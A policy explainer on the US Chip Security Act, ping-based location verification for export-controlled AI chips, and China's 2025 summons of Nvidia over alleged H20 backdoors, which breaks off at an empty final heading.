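# The Chip Security Act, location verification for AI chips, and Nvidia's "no backdoors, no kill switches" response

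## The Chip Security Act: what it requires and how far it has got

The United States restricts exports of the chips that data centres use to train and run the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Anyone selling these export-controlled AI chips to certain countries, above all China, needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of these chips. The US government says it is worried that the Chinese military would benefit from them.

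These controls work mainly at the moment of sale. Afterwards, BIS depends largely on what the buyer wrote in the paperwork. This leaves room for diversion, the movement of a legally exported chip to a place or user the export rules do not allow. Diverted chips commonly pass through a third country. For example, a front company in Thailand or Malaysia buys the hardware and ships it on to China. Nobody has a firm count of these chips, but Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. That range is too wide to be a good basis for deciding the scale of a policy, though even the low estimate is enough chips to fill a large data centre.

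The Chip Security Act is a bill in Congress that would make the Commerce Department require checks on advanced chips after they leave the country. Much of the dispute over the bill is about what these checks would involve. Location verification is any check that a chip is where its exporter or owner says it is, such as a site inspection or a signal from the chip itself. A kill switch is a function that lets someone other than the owner disable a device remotely. A backdoor is a built-in way to access a device that bypasses its owner's control.

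Location verification reports where a chip is and leaves it running, whereas a kill switch changes what the chip does. A backdoor is a means of access, regardless of how it is used, so a kill switch that the owner cannot refuse is a type of backdoor. An auditor counting serial numbers in a data centre needs no access to the electronics. Software on a chip that answers queries from a distant server is harder to classify. It is only a location check as long as it does nothing else, and the owner usually has to rely on someone else's assurance that this is the case.

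### The bill of May 2025

Senator Tom Cotton announced the Senate version, S. 1705, on 8 May 2025 in *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America’s Adversaries* (2025). Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House companion, H.R. 3447, a week later with seven co-sponsors, four of them Democrats. According to Cotton's summary, the bill covers export-controlled advanced chips and products that contain them, which include the servers in which most of the chips are shipped.

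Under the central provision of the House text, the U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), the Commerce Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to require that every covered product carry mechanisms that "implement location verification" before anyone exports it, re-exports it or transfers it inside a foreign country. The techniques would have to be "feasible and appropriate" on the day of enactment. Because 180 days is far too short to redesign a chip, the drafters were plainly thinking of software, or of something a company could add to existing hardware.

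On the same timetable, licence holders would have to report promptly to BIS if they obtained credible information that a product was somewhere other than the location on the licence application, that it had gone to a different user, or that someone had tampered with it or tried to. Tampering included attempts to spoof the location check. Exporters would have to report only what they learned, so an exporter with no working check would have had little to report.

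The bill also required the Secretary to study, within a year, what further mechanisms might prevent or detect unauthorised use. The study had to weigh their cost, their effect on performance, the risk of new vulnerabilities, and how much a smuggler would have to spend to defeat them at scale. Starting in the second year, and annually for three years after that, the Secretary had to review newly developed mechanisms and recommend whether to loosen export rules for chips that carried them. Under the confidentiality clause, the Secretary "shall prioritize confidentiality" in implementing the further requirements, but the clause does not limit what data a mechanism may collect or who may see it. The bill allowed the Secretary to keep a register of every covered chip's location and current user.

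### How the duty changed

In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a substitute that replaced the bill's full text. Laiba Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the substitute's main clauses and compares them with the 2025 deadlines. Huizenga then redrafted the measure as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The amendment is dated 28 June 2026, and the House Rules Committee posted it as *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

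| | Bill of May 2025 | Committee substitute, March 2026 | Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Location verification on every covered product | A mechanism that can reliably show illegal diversion to a "destination of concern", as far as practicable | The same, to the extent consistent with the Secretary's own recommendations to Congress |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year | One year |
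| Reports to BIS of diversion or tampering | Mandatory | Mandatory, through a final rule | Optional: the final rule "may" include them |
| Further mechanisms | Study within one year; the Secretary must then require those found appropriate | Study within two years; the Secretary may require them | Study within two years; the Secretary may require them |

The June text requires an assessment first. The Secretary starts it on the day of enactment, reports to Congress within 210 days, proposes regulations within 270 and issues a final rule within a year. The Secretary must still require some mechanism on every covered product sent abroad, but what that mechanism is depends on the assessment, so a Secretary who recommended a modest one would have to require only that.

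The bill's scope has also narrowed. The 2025 version required a report if a chip was at a location, or with a user, other than the one on the licence application. The 2026 version requires the mechanism to detect diversion to a destination of concern, which means a country under a US arms embargo, including China, or any other country the Secretary names. If a chip were diverted from Malaysia to a country outside that group, the 2025 version would have required a report, but the 2026 version does not require the mechanism to detect it.

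Inspections and company attestations can replace signals from the chip. The June amendment lists periodic on-site audits, periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for, and "ping-based" verification, in which a trusted server at a known place exchanges messages with the chip. Commerce may accept any of these, or another method that inspires "significant confidence", and may vary the choice by region and by company. Only a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or an entity the Secretary finds reliable may sign an attestation, and a US company must also certify that it keeps continuous and secure control over the chips, including their repair and disposal. Attestation would suit a large American cloud company running its own data centres abroad, while a foreign firm that buys chips outright would more likely face an audit or a ping.

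This loosening had begun by July 2025, two months after the bill's introduction, when a draft held by the House Rules Committee already counted audits and company certifications as chip security mechanisms. In its May 2026 cost estimate for the committee's version, the Congressional Budget Office wrote that the mechanisms could include "on-site audits, legal attestations, or location trackers" (CBO, 2026). Supporters often describe something stricter. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who backs the bill, said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged" (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*), but the June text contains no such rule.

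### Whether any clause provides for disabling a chip

Neither the 2025 bill nor the June 2026 amendment requires a kill switch, but the 2025 bill came closer. It ordered a one-year study that covered "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, a phrase broad enough to include slowing a chip down or switching it off. Within two years of finishing the study, the Secretary would have had to require any mechanism it found appropriate. The bill as introduced could therefore have led to a mandate for disabling chips if one official judged it appropriate.

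Huizenga's amendment drops that item from the study, along with workload verification, which means checking what sort of computation a chip is running. It also adds a rule of construction under which nothing in the section directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing stops a chip from working outside a set area. The amendment also specifies that the section does not mandate location checks that need physical changes to hardware.

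The clause is weaker than a ban because it says only that the section does not *direct* the Secretary to require a kill switch, which leaves open whether the Secretary may. The amendment also gives the Secretary discretion to demand "enhanced" mechanisms after studying "any other method" that seems appropriate for preventing unauthorised use. A court might well take the clause as evidence that Congress did not intend kill switches, but the drafters could easily have written a flat prohibition and did not. The June text therefore offers some reassurance to foreign buyers worried about remote shutdown, but does not rule it out.

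### What moved the bill

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the idea its first push by recommending that the government and industry explore using location verification features on advanced chips to keep them out of countries of concern. Supporters have cited this recommendation ever since. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga maintained that the bill "directly supports" the plan, and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, made much the same claim. The bill does follow the plan's direction, but a statutory duty goes further than exploring a feature with industry. The June amendment, which starts with an assessment, is closer to the plan than the 2025 bill was.

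In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of advanced AI chips to China, in a case involving the US server maker Super Micro. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill the following week, on 26 March, by 42 votes to none. In his release *UNANIMOUS*, Congressman Bill Huizenga cited the charges and an indictment from the previous autumn over chips that went to China through Thailand and Malaysia. Indictments are allegations and cover only the schemes that investigators found, but these suggest that licence paperwork alone had not stopped sales on a very large scale.

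The US government suspects Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner, of helping China obtain restricted chips. In November 2026, scrutiny of Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed strengthened calls in Congress for tighter limits, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

### The case for the bill and the case against

Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued that if the United States is going to export advanced chips, it needs confidence that they do not end up with the Chinese military. *Action Alert* (2026), from the advocacy group FDD Action, urged committee members to back the bill as a way to detect and prevent smuggling. The claim about detection is easier to defend than the one about prevention. BIS could infer from a failed check that a chip has probably been diverted, perhaps weeks earlier, but the June text provides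 no way to recover it. Any deterrent effect would come from resellers and middlemen knowing that a missing chip can be traced to them.

Reuters also reported that Chinese AI companies have been trying to rent Nvidia-powered computing outside China, which would get round the bill without smuggling. A chip that sits lawfully in a Malaysian data centre would pass a location check even while a Chinese customer used it over the internet. Other measures before Congress deal with remote access, but the Chip Security Act itself would close only one of several routes to the chips.

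Cotton presented the act as a way to sell more chips, arguing that better security would let the United States "continue to expand access to U.S. technology". The 2025 bill's preamble also mentions larger and more streamlined shipments to partner countries. The operative clauses require the Secretary to tell Congress of any recommendations for loosening the rules, but they don't require anyone to act on them.

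*Congress moves towards tighter limits on AI chip sales to China*, in the Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah (2026), reported that Nvidia and other companies in an industry group argued that chip tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible. Feasibility depends on how precisely a distant server can time a chip's reply. The objection is now a weaker reason to reject the bill. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review on 12 November 2026, reported that Nvidia had privately told Bill Foster, the bill's lead Democratic sponsor, that the tracking requirements were technically doable. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, to use its own tracking software. An audit also satisfies the June text, so a company could comply even if pings worked badly.

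The commercial objection is harder to dismiss. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, the former congressman Todd Tiahrt (2026) urged Congress to leave such measures out of the defense bill for the sake of the US chip industry. Foreign customers may turn to suppliers whose chips come without American oversight, and Huizenga's drafters evidently took that danger seriously. The June amendment requires the Secretary to assess foreign competitors every year. It also allows a waiver, but only if the Secretary finds that the mechanisms unduly burden US competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security, and that existing export powers have not dealt with the spread of foreign chips outside the rules. Congress gets 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis. CBO found that the committee's version imposes a mandate on private companies, but that its direct cost is below the threshold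 in federal law for an expensive mandate. That estimate leaves out lost sales, which the industry fears most.

Rehman, who claims no legal training, makes the opposite objection. The audits in the text are "periodic", and an operator who knows when inspectors are coming can move hardware before they arrive. The slower deadlines could also delay any enhanced mechanism until about four years after enactment. Both are sound readings of the text. But the deadlines are maximums, as Rehman accepts, and Commerce is free to write unannounced inspections into its rule. Whether it would do so depends on how willing the department is to enforce the law.

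### Where the bill stands

The bill's route into law is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual US defense policy law. Members like to attach other bills to it because Congress has passed it every year for over half a century. Huizenga's earlier discussion draft, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), would have added the act to the previous year's defense bill, but it did not become law. In December 2025 lawmakers also kept the GAIN AI Act out of the defense bill. That act would have given American customers priority in buying advanced chips, and Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) described the outcome as a victory for Nvidia.

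In the fiscal 2027 round, by contrast, the Chip Security Act was in the Senate's manager's amendment by 15 July 2026, according to a press report that Senator Jim Banks reposted as *Tech* (2026). A manager's amendment is a package of changes that a bill's floor managers put together. This one also included the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for a period, and the MATCH Act, on chipmaking equipment. Beijing denounced the move within days. On 12 November House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that a consensus was developing in Congress on limiting China's access to advanced chips.

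Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support for the chip bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cited Politico. Al-Eqtisadiah reported the next day, citing people familiar with the talks, that his was the last approval the negotiators needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills in the final package with only slight changes.

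The White House had taken no public position on any of the three bills as of mid-July, though Huizenga credits the administration with technical assistance on the text. President Trump has repeatedly backed keeping Blackwell chips from China, which the AI Overwatch Act addresses, but that doesn't commit him to anything on tracking. The White House often presses for final changes at this stage of a defense bill. In Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said Trump would have to sign almost anything the defense bill contained because he wants the military spending. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures pass at up to 65 percent.

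As of 4 December 2026, the negotiators were expected to release the package within days, and Congress had not yet passed it. Al-Eqtisadiah describes the negotiated Chip Security Act as requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring, so the negotiators appear to have kept the alternative to signals from the chip. The final wording will determine whether exporters must report a failed check to BIS or Commerce may merely ask them to.

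## How timing a chip's replies can show where it is

Huizenga's amendment would accept audits, company attestations or "ping-based" checks, but only the ping-based checks get evidence from the chip itself. In this method, called delay-based location verification, a trusted server at a known place (a landmark server) sends the chip a message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply must come from nearby. A working system would need many landmark servers, spread across the regions where companies may lawfully send chips.

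Network researchers have located computers by timing their replies since at least 2004, often to check which country a cloud company keeps its customers' data in. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne applied the idea to export controls in 2024, in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They concluded that software alone would probably be enough on existing chips.

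### What the server and the chip do

The chip first needs an identity that nobody can copy. The manufacturer gives each chip its own secret key and stores it in a protected part of the hardware. Brass and Aarne thought that the security modules already inside Nvidia and AMD chips could probably do this job. A check then has four steps:

1. The landmark server picks a random number (the challenge), sends it to the chip and starts a clock.
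2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the signature back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which only that chip's key could have made.
4. The server converts the elapsed time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The number has to be new each time, or someone could prepare the answer in advance. Engineers call a signed report like this an attestation, which is different from the company attestations in the bill.

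The conversion takes one line of arithmetic:

distance ≤ (signal speed × round-trip time) ÷ 2

The round-trip time is divided by two because it covers both the outward and the return trip. Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km per millisecond through optical fibre. Each millisecond of round-trip time therefore allows for a distance of at most 150 km at the vacuum speed, or 100 km at the fibre speed. The measured time also includes any time the chip spends signing its reply, so a slow chip looks farther away than it is.

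No signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum, so a distance limit based on that speed is certain. The speed of light in fibre gives a tighter limit, but using it relies on an assumption about how internet traffic normally travels. With the looser vacuum limit, the check fails to clear many chips that are where they should be. After trying some real network timings, Brass and Aarne thought this might happen more than half the time.

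### A server in Singapore and a chip declared to be in Malaysia

Malaysia is a realistic place to test the method. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Large-scale smuggling would leave a gap like this, though trade records can also disagree for innocent reasons.

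Suppose an exporter has declared that a chip is in Malaysia, and the nearest landmark server is in Singapore. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from that server.

| Round trip | Limit using light in a vacuum | Limit using light in fibre | Could the chip be in Shanghai? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 ms | 900 km | 600 km | No |
| 30 ms | 4,500 km | 3,000 km | Unlikely, but the strict limit allows it |
| 40 ms | 6,000 km | 4,000 km | Yes |

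The 6 ms reply rules out Shanghai, because a reply from there would take at least 25 ms even at the speed of light in a vacuum. It doesn't prove that the chip is in Malaysia, since the chip could be anywhere within 900 km of Singapore, including much of Sumatra. That hardly matters for the bill's purposes, because under the 2026 text the only question is whether a chip has gone to a destination of concern. Ruling out all of China requires a reply faster than roughly 13 ms, because the southern tip of Hainan island is about 2,000 km from Singapore.

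The 40 ms reply could have come from a chip in Shanghai or from one in Kuala Lumpur on a slow connection. Internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues, which can add long delays. In the data that Brass and Aarne used, the average round trip from Seoul to Shanghai took about 356 ms, slightly longer than the average to Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away.

Networks can add delay to a reply, but no reply can travel faster than light. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that a chip is near the server, while a slow one is only weak evidence that it is far away. The test can confirm that a chip is in a permitted region, but a failed check doesn't prove that the chip has left. Only a fast reply to a server inside China would prove that a chip was there, and few people would trust a server in China to report it. In line with this, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS,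 2025) recommended that chip designers add software that lets an owner prove a chip is *not* in China. After a failed check, BIS would still need an inspector or shipping records before it could accuse anyone.

### How precise the answer is

Timing a chip's replies to one server places it within a circle, and using several servers narrows its location to the area where their circles overlap. An unsigned technical plan that builds on the 2024 proposal and shares its title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, describes how to shrink that area. The landmark servers first time messages to one another over known distances to measure how far signals travel per millisecond on the local networks. Each server then times the chip repeatedly, typically about 20 times, and keeps only the shortest result, which is the least affected by congestion. The resulting estimate is much more precise than one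 based on the speed of light alone, but it is statistical and will sometimes be wrong. The plan would therefore flag a chip only after a consistent pattern over hours or days.

Published accuracy figures refer to this calibrated estimate. The plan cites academic work that achieved an accuracy of about 100 km in Europe with 80 servers, and similar accuracy in the United States with 450. Supporters of the bill quote similar figures. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund gives about 50 miles, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* gives a median of about 60 miles, which appears to be the same academic result converted to miles.

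The most favourable recent figure comes from *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The report puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which took the figure from Tech Times. Accuracy of 20 miles is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart.

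Any of these figures is accurate enough for a chip in Malaysia, but the differences matter near a border. Gdansk in Poland is only about 100 km (60 miles) from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, so a method with an error of 20 miles could still tell the two apart, but one with an error of 60 miles might not. The academic results come from Europe and the United States, where networks are dense, and according to the unsigned plan, accuracy in the permitted countries still needs testing. The 20-mile figure is best read as the method's accuracy in good conditions, which a data centre in Johor may not have.

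### Servers, software and cost

Brass and Aarne expected to need at most several dozen landmark servers, because they only had to rule out restricted countries. A few servers could cover a whole continent far from China and Russia, while East Asia would need about one per major city. Later estimates are higher. Mulligan (2025), in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, cited research estimating that fewer than 500 servers would give good accuracy worldwide. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gave IAPS's range as 100 to 500 servers, each costing roughly $25,000 a year.

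The cost depends on the number of servers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the network, plus less than $1 million to develop the firmware, the low-level software built into a chip. The 2024 estimate was under $1 million for set-up and several years of operation. Even the new upper figure is small for this industry. Mulligan mentions a deal in which more than 8,000 smuggled AI chips were worth $300 million, and at that price $12.5 million buys about 330 chips. The estimates don't cover investigators to follow up failed checks, and BIS is short of them.

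The manufacturer would have to change software but probably not hardware. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, who used to write firmware at Intel, told Mulligan that he didn't think it would be "that much work" for Nvidia. Someone has built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100 chip, using servers rented from Google's cloud. Owners would also have some work to do, because ordinary firewalls block unexpected messages from outside.

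It is uncertain whether timing checks will cover older chips. Nvidia has told customers that attestation in its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, works only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, according to a Tech Times report relayed by Voltgrid News. The prototype suggests that the H100, which is from an earlier generation, can answer a timed challenge, but Nvidia would have to choose to support this, and smugglers have already moved many chips of that age.

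### GPS, internet addresses and inspections

GPS is far more precise than timing, and can be accurate to a few metres in good conditions. But satellite signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre, and civilian GPS is easy to fake. In 2013, researchers at the University of Texas steered a yacht off course by faking its GPS signals, and its instruments showed nothing wrong. Internet addresses are no better as evidence, because locating a machine this way relies on public network records that weren't designed to withstand deception. Either method might be enough if the company reporting a chip's location has no reason to lie.

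Physical inspection is the more serious alternative to timing checks. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the CSET report, explained its findings to Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. The CSET team required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Of the methods it assessed, which included physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and various kinds of remote geolocation, only physical inspections and timing checks met all four criteria. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks did.

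This result comes from a model that depends on assumptions about how much smuggling there is and how smugglers respond. Feldgoise himself said that timing has "serious limitations" and treated inspections as a useful supplement, especially for following up leads. The finding also casts doubt on the company attestations that the June text allows, since a company's own statement would be hard to verify.

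Inspectors can be fooled too. According to the Super Micro indictment, the defendants put dummy servers with false labels in place of machines that had already gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the equipment runs, and suggest that a signed reply from a powered-on chip is stronger confirmation than a serial number. They would use timing as a continuous first check and send inspectors where it shows an anomaly.

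### What a passed check leaves open

This method works only if the secret key stays inside the chip, because the signature is the only evidence of which chip replied. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel treat it as a real possibility that someone with physical access could extract the key. They propose identifying a chip by small physical peculiarities of its hardware instead, and report up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. The results are promising, but the tests were far smaller than a system covering hundreds of thousands of chips.

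A chip that is switched off or disconnected cannot reply, so timing cannot locate chips while they are in transit or in a warehouse, which is when much diversion happens. If a chip never starts reporting, or suddenly stops, BIS has reason to ask questions, but only if it knows that the chip should be reporting. Several of the proposals therefore pair timing with a register of chips and their expected locations. The 2025 bill would have allowed such a register, which would carry its own costs.

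Timing checks also can't detect remote renting, because a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* raises this objection and also argues that tracking at scale would need vast infrastructure. Later estimates put the need at a few hundred rented servers, which makes the infrastructure claim hard to accept, but the objection about users is still valid. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Megaspeed alone spent $4.6 billion or more on Nvidia servers that it meant to rent to Chinese firms, including Alibaba. Any of those servers that stayed in Southeast Asia would have passed the timing checks.

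The Commerce Department regulates chip rental under a separate rule, in force since 19 November 2026. The rule requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026) explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* Nvidia has said that it will apply the remote-access rules worldwide and supports legislation to give them a firmer legal basis. Timing can do little to enforce these rules, because enforcement requires checking a cloud company's records to see who its customers are and how much computing each one gets.

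The timing exchange itself discloses very little. As Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, told Mulligan, it would show nothing about what the customer was doing with the chip. But some proponents have wanted to add restrictions on chips that fail the check. Brass and Aarne listed "region locking" among the possible responses to a suspicious result, in which a chip would stop working or slow down if nobody could verify its location. The unsigned plan also suggests throttling or deactivating chips after failed checks, once thorough testing has shown the system is reliable.

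Timing works without an automatic shutdown, and Huizenga's amendment does not direct anyone to require one. Because congestion can slow a reply, an automatic shutdown would sometimes disable lawful chips that had a bad connection. But foreign buyers who suspect that location checks are a first step towards remote control can find remote control described in the proposal that started the discussion.

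### Whether Nvidia could do it

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster told MIT Technology Review, in an interview published on 12 November, that Nvidia's reaction in private talks about technical safeguards had been "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that Foster said the company never put anything in writing, and that Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

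This is one politician's recollection, and it helps his own bill. But Foster is a former particle physicist who has designed chips, so he is less likely than most members of Congress to have misunderstood an engineer. He had also argued before the bill's introduction that much of the necessary technology was already in Nvidia's products, and independent experts agreed, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. Nvidia's public statements are close to the private remark. By May 2025, as Mulligan reported, the company had acknowledged that it was technically feasible to develop a system for sending limited data, including location. It has since confirmed that it is developing location checks that use communication delays to its own servers.

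The association's statement and Foster's account can both be true. One company may be able to build a feature that smaller members of its trade body would struggle to build, and a working feature doesn't prove that a mandate covering every exported chip would work. In March 2026, "untested" was a fair description of timing checks at that scale, but the H100 prototype already made "potentially infeasible" hard to defend.

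Nvidia has publicly argued more about whether location verification is needed than about whether it is feasible. In October 2026 MIT Technology Review asked Nvidia whether Fleet Intelligence could help prevent smuggling. Nvidia did not answer directly, but said that diversion was "a drop in the bucket" beside China's domestic computing power. Grunewald had given a larger estimate in 2025, telling The Economist that smuggled chips made up between a tenth and a half of China's capacity for training AI models.

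Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip and a check that the licence is valid before the chip could connect. This goes well beyond measuring distance. Whoever controlled the licences could stop a chip from being used, which is very close to a kill switch.

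## China's summons of Nvidia over the H20 chip

In May 2025, Foster first described his idea of blocking unlicensed chips. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), summoned Nvidia to answer questions about remote shutdown and alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip that the company made for the Chinese market.

### The H20 and the months before the summons

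Nvidia launched the H20 in 2023, after the US government barred it from selling more advanced chips to China, according to Yicai Global's *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns*. The H20 is a cut-down H100 that met the export limits of the time, and Chinese state media put its overall computing power at about 20% of the H100's. Wang Xinxi, a columnist quoted by Asia Times, thought Huawei's Ascend 910B had already overtaken the H20 in computing power, but said Chinese firms still used the H20 for its higher bandwidth and because it runs CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform.

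The Trump administration blocked H20 sales in April 2025. It agreed to let them resume after trade talks in London in June, where China agreed to restart shipments of rare earth minerals. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, announced the reversal in Beijing in mid-July, and the company ordered 300,000 more H20s, worth about $3.6 billion, from its Taiwanese manufacturer. Senior Democratic senators objected that the chip gave China capabilities its own chips could not (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*). The CAC's summons came about two weeks after the reversal.

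### What the CAC claimed and what it asked for

The CAC's notice is only a few sentences long and opens by referring to serious security problems in Nvidia's computing chips. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the notice as saying these problems have been "exposed", while Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), the state news agency's English report, uses the weaker "alleged". The CAC did not name a flaw, an incident or a researcher in either version, and the opening sentence is about Nvidia's chips in general.

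The CAC then said that US lawmakers had called for tracking functions on exported advanced chips. The Chip Security Act included such a requirement, but the bill had not advanced since its introduction. The White House's AI Action Plan had come out about a week before the summons.

In its most serious claim, the CAC said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's "tracking and positioning" and "remote shutdown" technologies were mature. It did not name the experts.

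The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) cited three laws: the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Each lets officials summon a company when they find a significant security risk (Articles 56, 44 and 64 respectively, according to Geopolitechs). A summons is not normally a penalty, and the fine for refusing to fix a security flaw is at most 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. The greater danger for Nvidia was a formal cybersecurity review. In 2023 the CAC reviewed the American memory-chip maker Micron and failed it within two months, after which some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove Micron's products. The CAC did not announce a review of Nvidia.

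China asked Nvidia to explain the risk of vulnerabilities and backdoors in H20s sold there and to submit supporting material. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, soon demanded "convincing security proofs", according to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*. This demand is hard to meet because Nvidia would have to prove that a very complex product has no vulnerabilities or backdoors.

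Nvidia replied the same day that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them". That wording does not mention location. But in May, Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) had noted that Nvidia had publicly said it could not track its products after selling them.

### Which experts the CAC probably meant

On 10 August, Yuyuantiantan, an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, published *How the United States Installs 'Backdoors' in Chips* (2025), which relied on Foster's remarks and a think-tank report, CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). Both are likely sources for the CAC's notice because they match it closely, but the article doesn't prove that CAC officials had read either.

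Foster's claim that Nvidia's chips already contained much of the tracking technology comes close to calling that technology "mature". But Reuters described his other aim, stopping unlicensed chips from starting up, as technically harder. Foster was still asking how chipmakers would do it, and the bill that followed ten days later left any such measure to a study.

The CNAS report is closer to what the CAC claimed. It found that chips from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple already had many of the features needed to enforce rules through hardware. It proposed that chips stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renewed their licence. But it found that current AI chips had only some of the necessary parts, and that commercial security features were typically not built to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access. It estimated that leading firms would need 18 months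 to four years to close these gaps. The report argued that none of this required secret monitoring or back doors.

"Mature" is therefore a poor summary of the American work, especially on remote shutdown. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated ping-based tracking highly feasible, but on a timescale of two to four years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) still listed remote disabling as needing research and development.

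However, the mechanisms in these studies had to withstand an owner determined to defeat them. A secret switch that nobody was looking for could be much cruder. A security expert at the Chinese company Qianxin told Yuyuantiantan that a shutdown function would be relatively easy to add in production, though expensive.

### Whether the H20 contains either function

No public evidence shows that the H20 contains a tracker or a kill switch. A US bill did propose tracking, and engineers largely agree that it is possible, but that does not mean the H20 already has either feature. The CAC does not appear to have published any technical finding about the chip since the summons.

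Yuyuantiantan described several ways to build a backdoor into an H20. A circuit in the power management module could cut the power after 500 hours of use, or the start-up firmware could check the chip's location and refuse to run. An update to Nvidia's software could also carry a hidden instruction. These designs are plausible, but the article doesn't report that anyone had examined an H20 and found a backdoor.

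Liu Xinran, a researcher at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told the Chinese newspaper Global Times that outsiders could not verify the H20 quickly because Nvidia keeps most of its design secret and its key drivers and firmware closed. Zhou Hongyi, who founded the security company 360, said American intelligence agencies might plant a backdoor without the manufacturer's help. If so, Nvidia's denial could be sincere but wrong. But the same suspicion would apply to almost any imported electronics, so it is not a reason to distrust the H20 in particular.

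A hidden tracker would also be of limited use in a chip that Nvidia sells lawfully in China, because the chip's country is already known. A precise enough tracker might still reveal a transfer to a military site. A kill switch would give Washington much more leverage, and a clean inspection would not permanently rule one out, since a later update could add it. CNAS had suggested using firmware updates to add an early form of operating licence to exported chips.

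### Why Beijing acted

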